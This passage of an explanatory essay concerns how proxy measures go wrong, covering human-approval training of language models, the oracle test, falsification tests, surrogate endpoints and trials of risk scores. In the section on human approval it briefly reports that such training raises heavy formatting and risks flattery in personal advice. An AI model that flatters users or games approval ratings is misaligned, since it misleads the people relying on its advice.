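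Chehbouni and colleagues still see good uses for these judges, such as testing long conversations that few people would have time to read, or sparing workers from sorting traumatic material.

### The case for human approval

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check whether a letter of condolence is good. For writing like this, a reader's reaction is the most direct evidence available, and for a joke it is close to what we mean by quality. Approval is a much weaker guide to advice about a drug dose, because most readers cannot tell whether the dose is right.

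Training on human approval has clear benefits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that was not. That experiment used approval both to train the smaller model and to evaluate it, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments, between a third and three fifths of the gain in reward reflected better quality, as judged by stronger reward models. A 2025 study by Frick and others also found that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted the results of training better than the other measures they compared.

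Asking people in advance what they want is a poor substitute for having them rate actual answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants' stated priorities, such as factual accuracy, did little to predict how much weight they gave to length or formatting. No kind of personal information the researchers tried improved predictions of people's choices by more than 0.13 percentage points. Ratings of actual answers reveal preferences that people do not mention when asked in general terms, although some of these are tastes they might not defend.

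Developers can also limit the use of approval to cases where they have no better measure of a good answer. In three series of open models that Wang and colleagues examined, the share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. It did not rise further in a final stage that rewarded only checkable results. But personal advice rarely has a checkable result, so developers would still rely on approval for the conversations in which flattery can do the most harm.

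## How to test a proxy

Testing a model on held-out cases only checks its predictions against the proxy, which is why the hospital cost score seemed unbiased until researchers compared it with patients' health. Other checks can expose a bad proxy before anyone relies on it, but they require things developers often lack, such as a second measure, a defensible assumption or an experiment.

Researchers who study how people work with predictions seldom run such checks. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on the subject and found that 66 treated the proxy as if it were the construct.

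### How data scientists choose what to predict

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. They typically started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They weighed validity against accuracy, simplicity, cost and whether the target would work in other places. They were often flexible about validity, but several had fixed cut-offs for accuracy. One continued a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7.

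A cut-off like this can favour a worse proxy. One participant wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney function was closely related to the blood markers the model used as inputs, so the model may have done better partly because its inputs and target measured nearly the same thing. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for patients.

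Another participant's team trained a model to flag coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. The team then realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone. They couldn't find a way to correct for these selective labels, so they abandoned the project.

The interviews covered fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, so they cannot show how common such choices are. But they suggest that teams keep using bad proxies because accuracy is a single number they can compare with a target, while validity has to be argued from several kinds of evidence.

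### The oracle test

A team can begin that argument before it has any data. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) propose a thought experiment called the *oracle test*, in which an oracle predicts the proxy perfectly for every person. If a worry remains even with the oracle, a more accurate model will not remove it.

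They applied the test to a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years if staff investigate. Even perfect predictions would leave four worries:

- Placement may be a poor measure of severe maltreatment, and a worse one for some racial groups, because people report and investigate families at different rates.
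- Staff have other things to consider. A family may need help even if nobody would remove the child.
- The oracle gives no reason for its prediction.
- Knowing that a placement will happen does not show whether any kind of help would prevent it.

The county had also tried a score that estimated the chance that someone would report a family again if staff did not investigate. A review of cases found that the score was a poor guide to which reports deserved an investigation, since people make repeat reports for many reasons that don't call for protective services. Even a score that predicted repeat reports perfectly would have had this problem.

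The oracle test takes very little effort, but it reveals only the problems that the people doing it can think of, and it does not show how large those problems are. Chouldechova and colleagues could suspect that placement measures maltreatment better for some groups than for others, but they needed other data to find out.

### Other proxies and assumed errors

Developers who have two proxies can train a model on one and test it on the other, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and chronic conditions. Child protection agencies, for example, may record confirmed allegations, repeat reports, foster care placements and hospital treatment. If a model trained on placements also picks out children whom hospitals later treat for injuries, that is good evidence for the model, because doctors record the injuries while the agency decides on placements. Picking out children with repeat reports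 would be weaker evidence, since the same neighbours and teachers may keep reporting the same families.

Comparing proxies is most useful when they have different sources of error. Even then, a disagreement does not show which proxy is wrong.

Where no second proxy exists, developers can use *sensitivity analysis*, which means working out how wrong the proxy would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 people released from jail in one city and 30 of 100 in another. If police catch a share c of those who reoffend and arrest nobody by mistake, then

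reoffending rate = rearrest rate / c.

The first city appears to have more reoffending, but the true rate is 50 percent in both if the first city's police catch 80 percent of reoffenders and the second city's catch 60 percent. If the second city's police catch a share less than three quarters of the first's, the second city has more reoffending.

The calculation gives the tipping point, but the actual shares have to come from another source. In the Tennessee data described earlier, recorded simple assaults led to an arrest about half as often in Memphis as in Nashville, so a difference large enough to reverse the conclusion is realistic.

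Developers can also create artificial data in which they know the truth and check whether a method recovers it. As Guerdan and colleagues warn, this shows only that the method handles the kind of error the developers built into the data.

### Coston's falsification test

A different approach is to name something that the model should not be predicting and check whether it predicts that better than its intended target. Coston turned this into a statistical test of discriminant validity. Developers choose one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and an impermissible one, such as race. The *loss* is a measure of how far a prediction is from what happened. If Yⱼ stands for each permissible outcome and Ỹ for the impermissible one, a model has discriminant validity in Coston's sense when

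average loss on Ỹ > average loss on Yⱼ, for every j.

The test follows the logic of falsification, in which a claim earns support by surviving a serious attempt to refute it. Rothstein's check on whether future teachers appeared to affect current scores used similar reasoning. Coston starts by assuming that the model is bad, meaning that it predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as one of the permissible ones. The model passes only if the data make this assumption implausible. With three permissible outcomes, the steps are:

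1. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each of the four outcomes, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. For each person, rank the four outcomes from the smallest loss (1) to the largest (4).
3. Average the impermissible outcome's rank over everyone. If the model predicted all four equally well, the average would be about 2.5.
4. Shuffle the four losses within each person many times. If shuffling rarely produces an average as high as the real one, the model passes.

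Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of people and the best-predicted for 2.4 percent. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either.

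The result for race is less striking than it looks, because 93 percent of the people in the data were White. After recalibration, a score that contained no information about anyone would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being White and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. Its average squared error would be 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065 for race and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for grades. It would seem to predict race better than grades, so it would fail the test. The AUC gives better reason for concern, because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

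Coston also tested COMPAS, with rearrest as the permissible outcome. The risk score narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. For being under 25, the p-value was close to 1. But the score's AUC was about the same for rearrest (0.70) as for being under 25 (0.69), and fewer defendants are under 25 than are rearrested, which gives age the same kind of advantage that race had among the law students. The test is therefore only weak evidence that COMPAS does little more than identify young people.

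Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, since there may simply have been too few data. A pass rules out only the impermissible outcome that the tester specified. COMPAS could pass for both age and race and still be a poor measure of crime, because the test assumes that rearrest is an acceptable proxy. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

### Heart rhythm drugs and the surrogate paradox

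Even a proxy that tracks the right construct can mislead people about what to do. For example, doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats, a proxy for a lower risk of death, reduced deaths. The researchers first gave patients a drug and included in the main comparison only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. The trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Although these drugs had improved the proxy, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on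 the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a *surrogate endpoint*, an early or convenient result that stands in for the one patients care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a good one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must be related to the true outcome. The most demanding criterion is that the treatment's whole effect must show up in the surrogate. If S is the surrogate, then

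P(death | S, treatment) = P(death | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk of death.

Suppose that 60 percent of untreated patients have frequent extra beats and that a drug reduces this to 20 percent. Suppose also that 10 percent of patients with frequent extra beats die and 2 percent of the others do. If Prentice's last criterion holds, the change in the death rate is

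(0.20 − 0.60) × (0.10 − 0.02) = −0.032,

so deaths fall from 6.8 to 3.6 percent. But if the drug also causes fatal heart rhythms in another 5 percent of patients, deaths rise to 8.6 percent. The criterion then fails, because 7 percent of treated patients without frequent extra beats die, compared with 2 percent of similar untreated patients.

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. The treatment may cause direct harm, or there may be a confounder, such as a badly damaged heart that causes both extra heartbeats and death. Suppressing the heartbeats would then not help the patient, and even a mild side effect would make the drug harmful on balance.

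The paradox can also arise because a treatment affects people differently. Suppose a school sends stern messages about attendance to 100 pupils. Ninety of them, who would have graduated anyway, attend five more days a year. The other ten, who were close to leaving, resent the messages, miss ten more days and drop out. Average attendance rises by 3.5 days, but graduation falls.

To check Prentice's criteria, researchers need a trial that records both the surrogate and the true outcome, the kind of trial that surrogates are meant to replace. Even a large trial cannot prove that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another.

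### Six applications at Meta

A company that runs many experiments can check a proxy against the experiments' eventual results. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such checks at Meta for proxies that replace a slow or expensive measure. The checks test whether the cases with both measures represent the whole population, whether the two measures agree for individuals and in totals or averages, and whether their relationship holds across settings.

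Meta used a proxy in four of the paper's six applications, after adjusting it in one case, and rejected every candidate in the other two. Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures for confidentiality but say that the relative sizes and conclusions are unchanged.

One proxy that passed was a model's prediction of whether customers would fail to pay, since the actual outcome takes at least 60 days to learn. The predictions were imprecise for individual customers. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the effect on the proxy closely tracked the effect on actual nonpayment (R² = 0.82), and the two effects had the same sign in 23 of them. Meta now uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps, but waits for the actual outcome when it needs to know how much the change helps.

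This test gives better evidence than a correlation between predicted and actual nonpayment, because it compares the effects of actions. The relationship it finds still might not hold for a new kind of change. In 1980s cardiology, for example, a relationship that had held for earlier drugs could fail for a drug that affected the heart differently.

The rejected proxies included three ways of estimating how many accounts on a messaging service were scams. Experts had reviewed only a small sample, in which accounts that someone had already flagged were heavily overrepresented. They judged 31.9 percent of the sample to be scams, but reweighting it to match all accounts lowered the estimate to 3.0 percent. With the same reweighting, the three proxies caught only 17 to 32 percent of the scams. Darmon and colleagues do not treat 3.0 percent as the true rate, because the sample included so few ordinary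 accounts.

These checks work because Meta can eventually observe nonpayment or pay experts to review an account. They show whether the proxy agrees statistically with that second measure, but not why, and they can't be used when no better measure of the concept exists.

### When a decision rule needs a trial

Unlike checks on a score, a trial can show what will happen when people use the score, if researchers randomly decide who gets it and then measure an outcome that matters.

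Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial with child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the workers could see a score predicting the child's risk of removal to foster care. They were free to ignore it. Access to the score reduced children's hospital visits for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, without raising the overall number of investigations.

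An accuracy test could not have predicted this, because workers did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarized a family's history, they had more time for the new allegation and for questions such as who had custody. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring workers to investigate every child above some score would probably not have helped. That estimate is less certain than the main result, since no group in the trial worked under such a rule.

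A trial also needs a good outcome measure. Hospital records are better than the agency's own because the agency's workers don't create them. But hospital records include accidental injuries, and they miss injuries that nobody takes to a hospital. If a visit from an investigator made some parents afraid to seek treatment, recorded injuries could fall without children being any safer.

When a trial is impossible, an accident may provide a similar comparison. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a technical constraint in a large American county's computer system that affected workers' access to a risk model. Such a comparison is reliable only if the constraint was unrelated to how much danger the children were in.

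A randomized trial is hardest to replace when nobody knows how much the action helps, when its effects differ between people, or when staff may respond to a score in unexpected ways. Most of the systems in the earlier sections meet at least one of these conditions.

### Whether to build the system at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that systems should be tested before they are used and that many would fail. It defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example, but PredPol is not, because it made predictions about places.

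Wang and colleagues make seven objections to systems that use predictions to make decisions about people. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the target may not match the construct. The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Errors fall unequally on different groups, people have no real way to contest a decision, and some will learn to game the system. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential applications, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Optum's Impact Pro, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and that critics should not have to prove harm each time.

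The evidence is uneven. For a life insurance tool, for example, all seven findings rest on partial evidence, which can include studies of similar systems or Wang and colleagues' own analysis. More importantly, listing a system's faults does not show that the alternatives are better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that written rules are often crude and untested.

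People who decide without a model also rely on proxies. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a caseworker short of time may treat living in a high-crime neighbourhood as a sign of drug use. Written rules do something similar when they use broad categories to decide who deserves help. Liu and colleagues cite research on American housing vouchers, where the priority categories mixed local ties and health needs with ideas about who deserves help, and nobody had stated what outcome the rules were meant to achieve. Removing a score therefore leaves the measurement problem in place and may make the proxies harder to find.

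A model trained on a bad label, however, can affect every family in the county in the same way, whereas one caseworker's bad proxy affects only that caseworker's families. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a model's developers, and the child protection trial shows that they can sometimes provide it. But the workers in that trial kept their discretion, so it does not support making decisions based on a score alone.

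Wang and colleagues also suggest alternatives, including simpler rules and partial lotteries. In a partial lottery, an institution sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. A lottery suits a tutoring programme better than a bail court, where people with similar cases have a strong claim to the same treatment. A tutoring lottery would provide the randomized comparison that Wisconsin's schools lacked.
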